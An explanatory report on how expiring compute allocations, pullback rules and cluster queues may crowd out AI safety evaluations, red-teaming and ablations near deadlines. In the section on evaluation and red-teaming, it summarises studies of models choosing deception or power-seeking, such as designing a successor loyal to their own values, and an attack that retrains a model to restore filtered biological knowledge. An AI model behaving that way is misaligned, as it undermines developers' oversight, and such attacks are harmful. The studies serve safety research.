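# Expiring compute allocations and the safety work cut near the deadline

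## What is an expiring compute allocation, and which safety work depends on it?

A compute allocation is an amount of computing time that a team may use until a set date. It may come from a public grant, a cloud rental or an employer's budget. Allocations matter in artificial intelligence because training a large model takes many specialised processors for days or months, and many teams train on machines they do not own.

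Some of the work on those machines tests whether a model is safe. Developers measure what the model can do, try to make it misbehave, and repeat parts of the training with something changed to see where a behaviour came from. These safety checks compete with training for the same machine hours, and many can start only once there is a trained model to examine. A team close to its end date might therefore finish the model and drop the checks. No published study seems to have measured how often that happens, so most of the evidence is indirect.

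### Counting the hours

Compute allocations are usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) used for one hour. Most large models train on GPUs. A team that has 384 GPUs for a week has 384 × 24 × 7 = 64,512 GPU-hours.

Some computing centres count in node-hours instead, where a node is one whole machine, and the conversion depends on how many GPUs each node has. On the Swing cluster at LCRC, a computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, one node-hour equals eight GPU-hours. On Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a node has four GPUs. GPU-hours measure time rather than work done, and a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so totals from different machines are only roughly comparable.

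### Where allocations come from

Governments give away time on public supercomputers through competitions. INCITE, a yearly American competition, gives research projects up to 60% of the available time on the largest machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge (INCITE, 2024). *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) values a typical award at several million dollars and puts the average 2026 award on Frontier at 827,000 node-hours. That is about 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about 378 GPUs running continuously for a year. INCITE awards normally follow the calendar year, though the next ones begin on 1 February 2027. Projects approved for two or three years must still apply for renewal each year. At NERSC, another US government computing centre, the current allocation year ends on 19 January 2027.

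Smaller public grants are often much shorter. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, the European Union's supercomputing body offers companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously. Projects that need more can have up to a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. In Britain, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes a route for small firms with up to 20,000 GPU-hours, and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists one for first-time users with up to 10,000. Both give the team three months from the start of the project, including any time spent getting its software to run. The larger *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months. Winners could not significantly delay the start, and they work under usage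 quotas, so they cannot count on saving all their hours for the end.

Commercial rentals have the most exact end times. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells reservations called Capacity Blocks, and as AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) describes them, one block can hold up to 64 machines with 512 GPUs, which is room enough for the 384 in the example above. The customer chooses a length of one to 14 days, or a whole number of weeks up to 182 days, and cannot cancel. Under the current rules in AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, every block ends at 11:30 Coordinated Universal Time on its last day, and AWS begins shutting down the machines at 11:00. An automatic notice goes out ten minutes before the shutdown begins, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. (For UltraServers, groups of machines with especially fast links between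 them, the customer loses the last 60 minutes instead of the last 30.)

AWS customers can buy more time, within limits. According to AWS's *Extend Capacity Blocks*, they must request an extension at least one hour before the block expires, which means by 10:30, and pay up front. AWS does not guarantee that capacity will be available. A customer who waits for the 10:50 notice is twenty minutes too late to request an extension. The shortest extension is a day, and AWS does not split blocks, so a team with 384 GPUs that needs three more hours to finish a test has to buy 9,216 GPU-hours. Google is stricter about changes. According to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, customers cannot modify a reservation after approval. Reservations last between one and 90 days, and at the end time Google stops or deletes the machines, whichever the customer has chosen in advance.

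A team that studies somebody else's model may need no GPUs of its own. It can query the model through an API, a connection that lets outside programs use a model on the company's machines, and pay by usage. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year and which OpenAI does not extend or renew. Eligible subjects include alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) and red-teaming. An expiry date may cut such a project short, but the safety check is the whole project, and there is usually no training run to displace it.

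Inside a company the allocation is a budget, which managers may reset each quarter, as OpenAI has done. Companies seldom publish their rules for this. The nearest public parallel is LCRC, which budgets its clusters by the quarter. Any extra hours a project receives during a quarter expire when the quarter ends. In LCRC's example, a project that gets 25,000 extra node-hours and uses 10,000 forfeits the other 15,000. LCRC also makes no new allocations in the last two weeks of a quarter, which is when a team that has misjudged its needs would ask for one. How far these rules apply to companies is uncertain, because a company's managers can change the budget at any time. AWS promotes a way for customers to share reserved GPUs among their teams and control who has access. An employee with a deadline on the last day of the quarter might get more hours by asking, but might equally lose them halfway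 through to a higher-priority project.

### Two ways to run out

Using up an allocation's hours has different consequences from reaching its end date. Under the *Allocation and User Account Policies* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, a project that has used up its hours can still submit jobs at very low priority, so a leftover test may still run if the machine has room. Once the end date passes, the project becomes "Expired", even if it has hours left, and its members keep their logins for three months to move their data elsewhere. INCITE also lets projects continue at reduced priority after they have used all their hours, but it holds no time in reserve for them. It may also take hours away from projects that are far behind in using theirs.

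In a cloud rental, time and GPU-hours run out together, because the 64,512 GPU-hours in a week's reservation elapse at the same rate whether the GPUs are working or idle. With a grant, either can run out first, and the remedy depends on which does. A later end date can let a team with hours left over run a test it would otherwise have cut. It does little for a team that has no hours left, because the grant was too small or training took more of it than planned.

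### Evaluation, red-teaming and ablation

An evaluation is a set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,174 questions on subjects such as deception and the pursuit of power. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, only one of which fits the developers' intentions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the official specification or to the model's own values. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the action that does not fit. Evaluations work on any checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so teams can run quick ones throughout training, but they normally leave the full set until the model is finished.

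Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous areas of biology from a model's training data, then attacked the model by training it further on such text to restore the knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words), over ten times more than models with earlier protections could. A more effective attack was to supply the dangerous information along with the question. The models could use that information, which a test of their memory alone would not have shown.

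Companies usually red-team their models late. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes in-house and outside specialists who probe models before release, and the company then summarises the findings in a public document about the model. Testing at this stage can change what companies release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

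An ablation repeats a training run or experiment with one element changed or removed, to find out what that element does. Tice and colleagues trained versions of one model that differed only in their training text about AI. The ordinary version picked the bad action on 45% of the questions for which the team had also written training documents. The rate fell to 9% when about 1% of the training text was documents about AI systems behaving well, and rose to 51% with the same amount about AI systems behaving badly. On a second set of questions, which had no matching documents, the good examples still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones made no difference. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so the week on 384 GPUs is enough for three runs.

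Teams do small ablations before the main training run, to choose the data and settings, and others afterwards, to explain the results. Many have nothing to do with safety, such as removing part of the training data to see whether the model gets worse at mathematics. The same experiment becomes a safety check if the team's measurements at the end show which data or training step made the model safer or less safe. One set of runs can serve both purposes. Tice and colleagues, for example, also gave their models seven tests of general ability and found that the safer training lowered scores by at most four percentage points on average. So a list of cancelled runs alone doesn't show how much safety work a team lost.

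Training doesn't always take all the available hours, either. O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving their models once they scored 50% on a public test of biology knowledge, and used the rest of their computing budget to compare filtered and unfiltered data. But theirs was a safety project from the start, and its purpose was to make those comparisons. A team trying to build the best model it can has less reason to stop early.

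### Three deadlines that look alike

A project may have several deadlines, so blaming a skipped check on "the deadline" can be ambiguous. When a compute allocation ends, the team loses its machines. After a conference paper deadline, the team still has its machines and can run a missing experiment, but too late for the submission. After a product release, the team still has its machines and can usually still test, but the public already has the model. If red-teaming finds a flaw a week after release, users have already had a week to find it.

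These dates often fall close together, and one may cause another, as when a company sets a launch for the end of the quarter in which it budgeted the training. It is still often possible to tell which date caused the work to be cut. If a company skips a round of red-teaming while it has GPUs to spare, the release date is the more likely cause, and more computing time would not have helped. The expired allocation is the most likely cause when a university group with no product to release and no paper due loses its cluster with two ablations still waiting to run.

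The end date caused a check to be missed if the team would have run it had the allocation ended later and everything else stayed the same, including the number of hours, the staff and the release date. The team probably would have run it if they had planned the check, still had hours for it when the allocation ended, and never ran it anywhere else. They probably would not have if the hours were already gone or the check was never in the plan. Unplanned checks are hard to judge, though, because a team that wrote its plan with the end date in mind may have left the check out for that reason. If the team runs the check a few months later on its next grant, it is only delayed, which may be harmless for a research model but serious for one already in public use.

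The cleanest evidence would come from a funder that gave similar teams the same number of computing hours and randomly assigned their end dates. Britain's *AI open access call* uses partial randomisation to choose which of the applications that pass expert review receive computing time, but not to decide whether a project runs for six or twelve months.

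## What do shared clusters do with unused hours and waiting jobs as the end date nears?

Months before its allocation ends, a team can lose hours it hasn't used. Clusters cannot store computing time, so an idle GPU hour is lost. If every project saved its hours for the end of the year, the machines would be half empty in spring and overloaded in winter. Several public computing centres therefore make pullbacks, in which they take hours from projects that are slow to use them and give them to other projects.

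The US Department of Energy (DOE) publishes detailed pullback rules, which differ between programmes such as INCITE and the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). ALCC favours risky research close to the department's mission. InsideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) puts ALCC's share at 10% to 30% of the available time on each of four large machines. NERSC has separate rules for the projects that DOE's science offices sponsor on its Perlmutter machine.

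Many of these projects simulate physical things such as earthquakes or new materials, but the same rules apply to AI teams. DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* lists AI among the work ALCC supports. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* reports a 2024 award to Abhinav Bhatele of the University of Maryland for training new types of neural network and releasing them openly. The award included 600,000 node-hours on Frontier, or about 2.4 million GPU-hours.

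### Pullback dates and percentages in 2026

Argonne and Oak Ridge review INCITE projects on 1 May and 1 September. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* gives the thresholds for Argonne's largest machines, and OLCF, the equivalent centre at Oak Ridge, uses the same ones. The percentages are upper limits, and ALCF decides case by case how much to take back after talking to the project's leader.

Official pages give different rules for when ALCC projects lose unused time. ALCF still lists a rule under which projects must use half their award in the first seven months or lose any unused time above half the award. The 2024 version of the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* set a single cut, on 15 January 2025, while the 2026 version sets two, on 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027. The 2026 version is in force, since it comes from the office that runs the programme and names the current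 allocation year. The November date has already passed.

| Programme | Review date | Share of award used | Share of unused hours removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 1 May | under 10% | up to 30% |
| INCITE | 1 May | 10% to 15% | up to 15% |
| INCITE | 1 September | under 10% | up to 75% |
| INCITE | 1 September | 10% to 33% | up to 50% |
| INCITE | 1 September | 33% to 50% | up to 33% |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | under 10% | 25% |
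| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | under 25% | 50% |
| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

A team's estimate of how many hours it will lose depends on which ALCC page it reads. Suppose a project with 1,000,000 hours lost nothing in November and has used 40% by the next review. It would keep everything under the 2024 rule and lose 100,000 hours under the rule that ALCF still lists. Under the current rule, it loses 150,000 hours, a quarter of its unused 600,000. ALCC's percentages are also fixed, while INCITE's are maximums. Project leaders get an email reminder two weeks before a cut and can request an exemption until one week before it, so a leader who relies on the reminder has a week to ask.

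An INCITE project that has used 300,000 of its 1,000,000 hours by 1 September is below the 33% threshold, so it can lose up to half of its unused 700,000 hours, which could leave it with 350,000. If the team had planned 500,000 hours of training for the autumn and 200,000 hours of evaluations and ablations for December, the remainder would not cover even the training. Projects can also lose hours at the May review. In OLCF's example, a project of the same size that has used only 50,000 hours by 1 May forfeits 285,000.

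Because the thresholds are steps, a project can lose many hours over a small difference in use. On 1 September, an INCITE project that has used 49% of its 1,000,000 hours can lose up to 168,300 of them, while a project at 50% loses nothing. A team at 49% therefore has a good reason to run 10,000 hours of something in August, which could equally be an evaluation of an early checkpoint or a training run that nobody needs.

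INCITE awards begin a month later than usual in 2027, so if the centres keep 1 May as the first review date, new projects will have three months instead of four to reach 15%.

Under NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, cuts are based on how each project's use in the first three quarters compares with the quarterly estimates in its proposal. In 2024, a project behind its plan lost half the difference between planned and actual use (NERSC, 2024). In NERSC's example, a project with 10,000 node-hours planned to use 2,500 in the first quarter but used 1,000, so it lost 750, half of the 1,500 shortfall. NERSC made the calculation separately for GPUs and CPUs. It changes the dates and amounts every year, so the 2024 formula shows the method but may not match the 2026 cuts.

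When NERSC takes unused hours from a project, they go back to the DOE science office that sponsored it. The office's managers can give them to any project, including the one that lost them. NERSC doesn't cut new projects' hours in their first 60 days. In 2024 it considered exemption requests before the April cut but did not expect to grant any before the July and October cuts.

Hours left after all the cuts still expire. According to NERSC's *Allocation Year Transition*, no balances carried over from 2023 to 2024. NERSC also stopped accepting new projects for its 2025 allocation year on 1 November, more than eleven weeks before that year ended. A team that realized in November that it needed a separate project for its tests had to wait until late January.

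### Why late work is safer under a plan

None of these rules mentions safety checks, so their effect on such work is inferred here from the timing. A team can run full evaluations, red-teaming and later ablations only once it has a trained model, so the hours for them stay unused for most of the year even when the project is on schedule. Under a flat threshold, those hours count the same as hours the project will never need. If the centre instead measures use against the project's own plan, the team can declare in advance that it will use a large share in the last quarter, and it won't be counted as behind.

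The National Laboratory of the Rockies works through a case of this kind in NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions*. Two projects each have 100,000 units of computing time, and both use 9,000, then 20,000, then 25,000 in the first three quarters. One of them, "Renewables", had planned 25,000 for every quarter. The other, "Efficiency", had planned 10,000 for the first quarter, to develop its software, and 30,000 for each of the others. After the first quarter Renewables has used 36% of what it planned and loses 13,750 units, while Efficiency has used 90% and loses nothing. Renewables later catches up, but NLR does not return the units. Efficiency enters the last quarter with 46,000 units and Renewables with 32,250. (NLR gives 33,500 for Renewables, because its calculation switches from 13,750 to 12,500 partway through.)

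The danger from flat thresholds is limited. An INCITE project that uses its hours evenly will have used about 67% by 1 September, and projects that have used at least 50% lose no hours under the rules. So a team that has finished training by then can hold back 40% of its award for safety checks without losing any of it. A team is at risk if it spends the spring preparing data and running small trials, trains in the autumn and tests in December. Even that team may keep its hours at Argonne if it convinces ALCF that it will use them. There seem to be no published figures on how often ALCF takes the maximum.

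A plan doesn't protect late work completely, either. Teams write their quarterly estimates months in advance, and training often slips. If a run planned for spring starts in summer, the project falls behind its plan and loses hours. Those hours aren't assigned to training or testing, so the team has to choose which work to cut, when training is already under way and the checks have not begun. NERSC also reserves the right to step in if too many projects plan to use their hours in the same quarter, so not everyone can save hours for the end of the year.

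### Too many hours and too few

According to NERSC's figures for 2024, some projects had far too much GPU time while others were running out, so pullbacks don't necessarily mean that computing time is plentiful. NERSC counted the projects that were on pace to use at least 90% of their initial award by the end of the year, and those that had already used that much.

| Date | On pace to use at least 90% | Already used at least 90% |
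|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | 27.0% | 7.3% |
| 1 July 2024 | 36.3% | 14.1% |
| 1 October 2024 | 39.7% | 23.9% |

By October, nearly a quarter of NERSC projects had little or nothing left of their original award, with more than three months to go. About another 36% were on course to leave more than a tenth of theirs unused. Near the end of the first quarter, more than half of all projects had used less than 8% of their allocation, and more than a fifth had used none. The figures cover projects in every field, and NERSC does not report AI projects separately.

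Older data from a different set of machines show the same mixture of unused and almost fully used allocations. Simakov, White and colleagues (2018), in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, counted 13,226 allocations that the US National Science Foundation's computing programme awarded between July 2011 and December 2016. Researchers never used 4,688 of them, but most of those were small, and researchers used about 89% of all the hours awarded. A project with time on three machines counted as three allocations, so some of the unused ones belonged to active projects. Researchers used 97% of the hours in the largest 1% of allocations and 39% of those in the smallest quarter. If AI projects behave similarly, a team with a large award is more likely to run short of hours than to have some left for tests at the end.

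Part of the mismatch begins with the application. For *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2016), Chen, Poon and colleagues spent six months among NERSC users and staff and interviewed 15 people, four of them scientists who ran their own research on the machines. One of these scientists asked for 62 million hours and received 50 million, and concluded that they should ask for 75 million next time to get the 62 million the work needed. Another asked for 15 million and received 12 million, but got the missing 3 million during the year as staff kept raising the quota just ahead of the project's use.

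Both scientists acted sensibly, but padded requests make planning harder for everyone. A team that pads its request and then receives all of it may fall behind its own estimates and lose the surplus in a pullback. The interviews are ten years old and the sample is tiny, so they show that padding happens but not how common it is. They also point to limited staff time as a reason hours go unused. The scientist with the 15 million hours chose how many simulations to run based on how much of a person's time it took to manage them. Extra GPU-hours will not keep an ablation from being cut if nobody on the team has time to set it up and read the results.

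Saving hours may also count against a team the following year. In December 2025 Alexander Austregesilo of Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, told colleagues that their project would get 50,000 node-hours at NERSC for 2026, much less than it had requested. The project had so far used only 86,000 of its 200,000 hours for 2025, largely because the team had made its software more efficient. Austregesilo (2025), in *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award*, assumed that the low use was part of the reason for the smaller award, and added that the team could apply for more if it used everything by summer. He was guessing at NERSC's reasons, but a team that shares his belief has an incentive to use its hours early, and may then have less left for tests.

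A project that runs out of hours early can get more. According to meeting notes on the website of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, another project on Perlmutter used up its hours before the same allocation year ended. A team member contacted NERSC, which added 50,000 hours on ordinary processors. The team then wondered whether it could ask again if those ran out too.

### Running past 100%

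Projects at Argonne can also keep running jobs after they have used their whole award, which the centre calls overburn. Under ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*, INCITE and ALCC projects in the first 11 months of their allocation year can keep jobs that need at least a fifth of the machine in the regular queues until they reach 125% of their award. Smaller overburn jobs go into "backfill", where they run at low priority on whatever the other jobs leave free.

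These terms suit training much better than testing. A team whose training has overrun can continue a very large run at normal priority, while its evaluations, which may need only a few GPUs, wait in backfill. In the twelfth month, when a team is most likely to be testing a finished model, even large jobs lose their place in the regular queues. The team can request extra hours for a stated goal, but ALCF wants the request 15 days before the next quarter starts. ALCF also tells users that projects that exhaust their awards early have the best chance of benefiting from overburn, so overburn, like the pullbacks, favours teams that use their hours quickly.

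Low priority delays small jobs less than large ones. Pawsey's *Jobs Have Low Priority*, advice from an Australian computing centre to users whose jobs are slow to start, recommends shorter and smaller jobs because they fit into gaps in the queue. Many evaluations are short and small. ALCF also lets projects that have used up their award run jobs in its debugging queue. A quick test on four GPUs might therefore start within the hour, while an ablation on 400 GPUs might still be waiting when the allocation ends.

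Some centres have been stricter. On Titan, which Oak Ridge has since retired, OLCF treated jobs from a project over its allocation as if the team had submitted them 30 days later than it did. Above 125% of the allocation, the penalty was 365 days, and the project could run only one job at a time. At Argonne, ALCF's *INCITE Overburn Policy Active on Theta*, a notice for an older machine, set the December limit at 110%.

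Other countries' centres discourage a late rush in different ways. The Swedish centre NSC blocks projects that go too far over their allocation. *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use* puts the limit at about 1.5 times the allocation for a project that runs its jobs evenly. Recent jobs count more than older ones, so a project that does nothing for three weeks and then runs everything at once can hit the limit even if it uses less than its monthly allocation. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling* warns research groups that they are less likely to get their full share if they use it in bursts or put it off until later in the period, and a team that holds back a block of hours for final tests does both.

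Once a project at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility ends, the team can no longer run jobs and has 30 days to retrieve its files. The facility deletes the data after 90 days. A team that plans to test its model on a later grant has to copy the checkpoint elsewhere within the first 30 days.

### Waiting in the queue

A job that is still waiting when the allocation ends can't use the hours that remain. On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler decides which job starts next, and users find it hard to predict when theirs will start. A scientist interviewed by Chen and colleagues had seen one job start an hour after entering the queue at number 1,300. Another job got to about number 100, was at 1,500 the next time the scientist looked, and then started. A NERSC staff member said users always wanted to know when a job would start, but staff could never really tell them. Another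 scientist's largest job, on about 60,000 processors, waited almost a week.

Users ask for more time than they expect to need because the scheduler stops any job that exceeds its requested time. One scientist requested an hour for simulations that usually took 20 minutes, because a few had taken 45. Longer requests tend to wait longer, so this caution adds to the delay. The habit is reasonable when the end date is months away, but in the last days of an allocation the extra wait could keep the team from running the test before the allocation expires.

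The most detailed record of what happens to evaluation jobs in a queue is *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). It covers two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory from March to August 2023, with 4,704 Nvidia A100 GPUs in total. The laboratory used them to develop language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

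On the Kalos cluster, evaluation accounted for 92.9% of the jobs but only 0.8% of the GPU time. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad collection of text, accounted for 3.2% of the jobs and 94.0% of the GPU time. On the other cluster, Seren, evaluation again made up the most jobs, and pretraining took 69.5% of the GPU time.

Evaluation jobs waited longest of any kind, although a typical one needed fewer than four GPUs and pretraining jobs often needed more than 100. Earlier studies of GPU clusters had found that large jobs waited longest. The Shanghai laboratory had reversed this pattern by reserving most of its GPUs for pretraining and running evaluations at lower priority on the few that were spare. It also submitted evaluations in large batches, because it tested every checkpoint on around 60 sets of questions, and the jobs in a batch competed with each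 other.

Some of the delay came from how the jobs used their GPUs. When a 7-billion-parameter model was tested on programming, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time, and the GPU sat idle for the last 19% while the job checked whether the model's programs worked. With some other tests, scoring left a GPU idle for up to 30 minutes. The laboratory then wrote software that loads the model onto each machine once, moves the scoring to ordinary processors and divides the tests more evenly between GPUs. On a set of 63 tests, this cut the total time by a factor of 1.3 on one machine and 1.8 on four. A team near its end date could speed up its tests the same way without any extra hours.

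The trace shows which work the laboratory put first on ordinary days. It does not show that anyone dropped an evaluation, and since the laboratory owned the clusters, no allocation was about to expire. But if a team with a fixed end date ranks its jobs in the same order, its evaluations are the most likely to still be in the queue when the machines shut down. The evaluations in the trace were mainly progress checks during training, such as programming tests, and took 0.8% of GPU time, so running them first would have delayed pretraining very little. Thorough safety checks can need far more computing time.

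Small jobs can wait a long time even when nobody has given them low priority. In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded a week of activity on a university cluster with 219 GPUs. Short exploratory jobs, with a median running time under 30 minutes, made up 62% of submissions and used 11% of the GPU-hours. Their median wait was 47 minutes, so a typical job spent longer in the queue than running. The scheduler took jobs in order of arrival and had no way to predict which would be quick, so short jobs waited behind long ones.

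*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) studied 7,399 jobs over ten days in autumn 2024 on a Princeton University cluster with 319 GPUs. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. If those waits are typical, a multi-GPU ablation submitted two days before an allocation ends has about an even chance of never starting. An evaluation that fits on one GPU would probably run. About a third of the jobs in the study stopped when they hit their requested time limit, some by design and others because the user had requested too little time.

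Whether evaluations wait longest therefore seems to depend on how a centre runs its queue. They waited longest where the developer had reserved its GPUs for training, but at Princeton small jobs of any kind got through fairly quickly. The university evidence is thin, because neither study separated evaluations from other small jobs, and a week or ten days may not be typical of the year. Computer science also used only 4.9% of the GPU time in the Princeton sample, compared with 38.2% for chemistry.

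### Surges before paper deadlines

When several groups on a cluster prepare papers for the same conference, queues ought to lengthen in the days before the deadline. None of these cluster studies measured this. The two university studies are too short to compare a deadline week with a normal one, and *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* does not report waiting times by date. Computing centres keep records of every job, so someone may have measured it elsewhere.

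Some evidence suggests that demand comes in bursts. On the cluster Wang and colleagues studied, researchers submitted most of their jobs between 10:00 and 12:00 and between 14:00 and 18:00. These bursts used up whole groups' quotas, and GPUs then sat idle until the next busy period, so average use of the GPUs' computing capacity over the week was only 19.8%. A conference deadline might have the same effect on a larger scale, with groups reaching their limits while part of the cluster is free.

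At least one centre, the National Laboratory of the Rockies (until recently NREL), suggests that users with an approaching deadline run their jobs at high priority. The laboratory promises only "a small priority boost", and these jobs use up an allocation at twice the normal rate. A 60-hour job would use 120 hours, so a team with 100 hours left could not run it at high priority.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its job records, including when each job entered the queue and when it started. The records cover May 2023, when papers were due for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, so a researcher could check whether evaluation jobs waited longer that month.

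## Why might safety checks be cut before training, and do deadlines elsewhere have that effect?

A crowded queue delays tests that a team still wants to run. A team may also decide to drop tests, and there are reasons to expect it to cut them before it cuts training.

Since the full set of evaluations comes last, any days lost to late data or a restarted run reduce the time left for testing. Such delays are routine. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that about 40% of jobs in Shanghai AI Laboratory's records failed, and that completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of the GPU time. Some of the remaining GPU time was useful, because a long run that crashes can resume from its last checkpoint, but hardware failures still slowed pretraining significantly.

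Cutting a training run short is also more noticeable than cutting evaluations or ablations short. A run that stops halfway looks like a failure, and even one that stops a few per cent early gives a model slightly worse than the team promised. Many teams reduce the size of the model's learning steps on a schedule fitted to the full run, so they lose some performance if they stop early at any point. An evaluation that covers half the planned questions still produces a score, and a team that planned four ablations and ran two can write up those two.

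Safety checks may also be cut because outsiders can't easily tell that they are missing. Funders and managers can try out a model and compare its scores with those of other models, but they won't see that a test was skipped unless the proposal listed it and somebody goes back to check. Martinez Montes, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 software testers in Sweden for *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing* and concluded that testers' successes are invisible, because a defect caught in time leaves no trace. When a defect reaches users, though, colleagues ask the tester why it got through, which gives testers a reason to resist cuts. A research group whose model has no users may never be asked, and so may not have that reason.

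Only the point about order follows from how the work is done. The other two are guesses about how people choose, and nobody seems to have asked AI teams about them.

### A million hours, worked through

The effect of the order can be put in a formula. Let H be the total hours in the allocation, T the hours planned for training and C the hours planned for checks. Let r be the overrun, as a fraction of T. If the team always finishes training first, then:

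hours left for checks = max(0, min(C, H − T(1 + r)))

The checks get whatever training leaves, but never more than C and never less than zero.

Suppose a team has an allocation of 1,000,000 GPU-hours and plans to use 850,000 for training and 100,000 for checks. It leaves the other 50,000 unassigned as a margin for overruns.

| Overrun | Hours training needs | Hours left for checks | Share of checks lost |
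|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 850,000 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 5% | 892,500 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 10% | 935,000 | 65,000 | 35% |
| 15% | 977,500 | 22,500 | 77.5% |
| 20% | 1,020,000 | 0 | 100% |

The margin covers an overrun of up to 5.9%. Each additional percentage point takes 8,500 hours from the safety checks, or 8.5% of their time, and an overrun of about 17.6% leaves no time for them. At 20%, the training run is also 20,000 hours short.

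The loss is steep because training is so much larger than the checks. A 10% overrun leaves the team 35,000 hours short, which is 35% of the hours for checks but only 3.7% of the hours training now needs. A team willing to stop training slightly early could keep every check, so the result in the table depends on the team refusing to do that.

Underruns don't make up for overruns. Suppose training is equally likely to need 10% more than planned or 10% less, so that on average it comes in on budget. An overrun takes 35,000 hours from the checks, but an underrun adds nothing to them because the team had planned only 100,000 hours of checks. The average loss is 17.5% of the checks, unless the team thinks of extra tests to run when training runs under.

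A pullback lowers H. If the computing centre takes back 50,000 hours in September, the margin is gone, and a 10% overrun leaves 15,000 hours for checks instead of the 65,000 it would leave without the pullback.

The formula covers only GPU-hours, but a team can run out of days first. On 400 GPUs, 100,000 GPU-hours of checks take more than ten days. If training finishes four days before the allocation ends, the team can use at most 38,400 GPU-hours, however many remain in its account.

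### Why the checks might survive

Many evaluations are too small for this to matter much. Those on the Kalos cluster in Shanghai ran on spare GPUs and took under 1% of the GPU time, so they hardly competed with training. Most jobs on the laboratory's two clusters needed only one GPU, and the median job of any kind lasted two minutes.

A team that tests its checkpoints during training, as the laboratory did, has some results even if the final round never runs. It also has a selfish reason to keep these tests, because they help it train a better model. That reason is weaker for a test of whether the model deceives people, since the results may not be useful for the next week of training.

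Checks that need little compute are not necessarily safer inside the allocation, because a team with small checks would probably plan a longer training run. Suppose the checks in the example need only 8,000 hours, or 0.8% of the award. If the team still plans 850,000 hours of training, the checks lose nothing until the overrun reaches 16.7%. If it plans 942,000 hours and keeps the same margin of 50,000, the checks start to lose hours at an overrun of 5.3% and have none left at 6.2%. Small checks are far easier to run somewhere else, though, because eight GPUs can supply 8,000 hours in six weeks.

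A team that saves a checkpoint before it loses access can test the model later on a departmental machine, a short cloud rental or its next grant. Training is much harder to move, because it may need hundreds of closely linked GPUs and software that the team has tuned to one machine. A sensible team might therefore spend its last hours on training. The missing tests would look like neglect in the cluster's records, even if the team ran them all a month later.

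The plan can still fail if the person who was going to run the tests has moved to another project by then, or if the model is already public. Large ablations would also take too long on a departmental machine. Those in *Alignment Pretraining*, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, would each take more than three months on eight GPUs.

Some teams will have the opposite problem and reach the last week with hours to spare. A team might have 30,000 GPU-hours left, with 250 GPUs and five days to use them before they expire. It doesn't have time for another large training run, but evaluations, automated red-teaming and small ablations are among the few things it can finish. In that case the end date leads to tests that the team would otherwise not have run. There seem to be no records of how AI teams use compute that is about to expire, but economists have studied how American government agencies spend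 expiring budgets.

### Budgets that expire

Most US federal agencies must spend their discretionary budgets by the end of the fiscal year or return what is left to the Treasury. They also have an incentive to spend because Congress may take unspent money as a sign that the budget was too large, and cut the next one (Chicago Booth Review, 2013). The physicist at Jefferson Lab similarly thought that his project had lost computing hours at NERSC because of low use.

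Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, looked for the effects of expiring budgets in federal procurement data. The data covered 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, according to *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Agencies made 8.7% of the year's spending in its last week, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

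An agency might hold money back for emergencies and, when none comes, spend it on something useful, so a surge is not necessarily waste. Liebman and Mahoney therefore also compared the quality of 686 major information technology (IT) projects, worth $130 billion, using ratings from the agencies' own chief information officers. Projects from the last week of the fiscal year were between 2.2 and 5.6 times more likely to score below the median.

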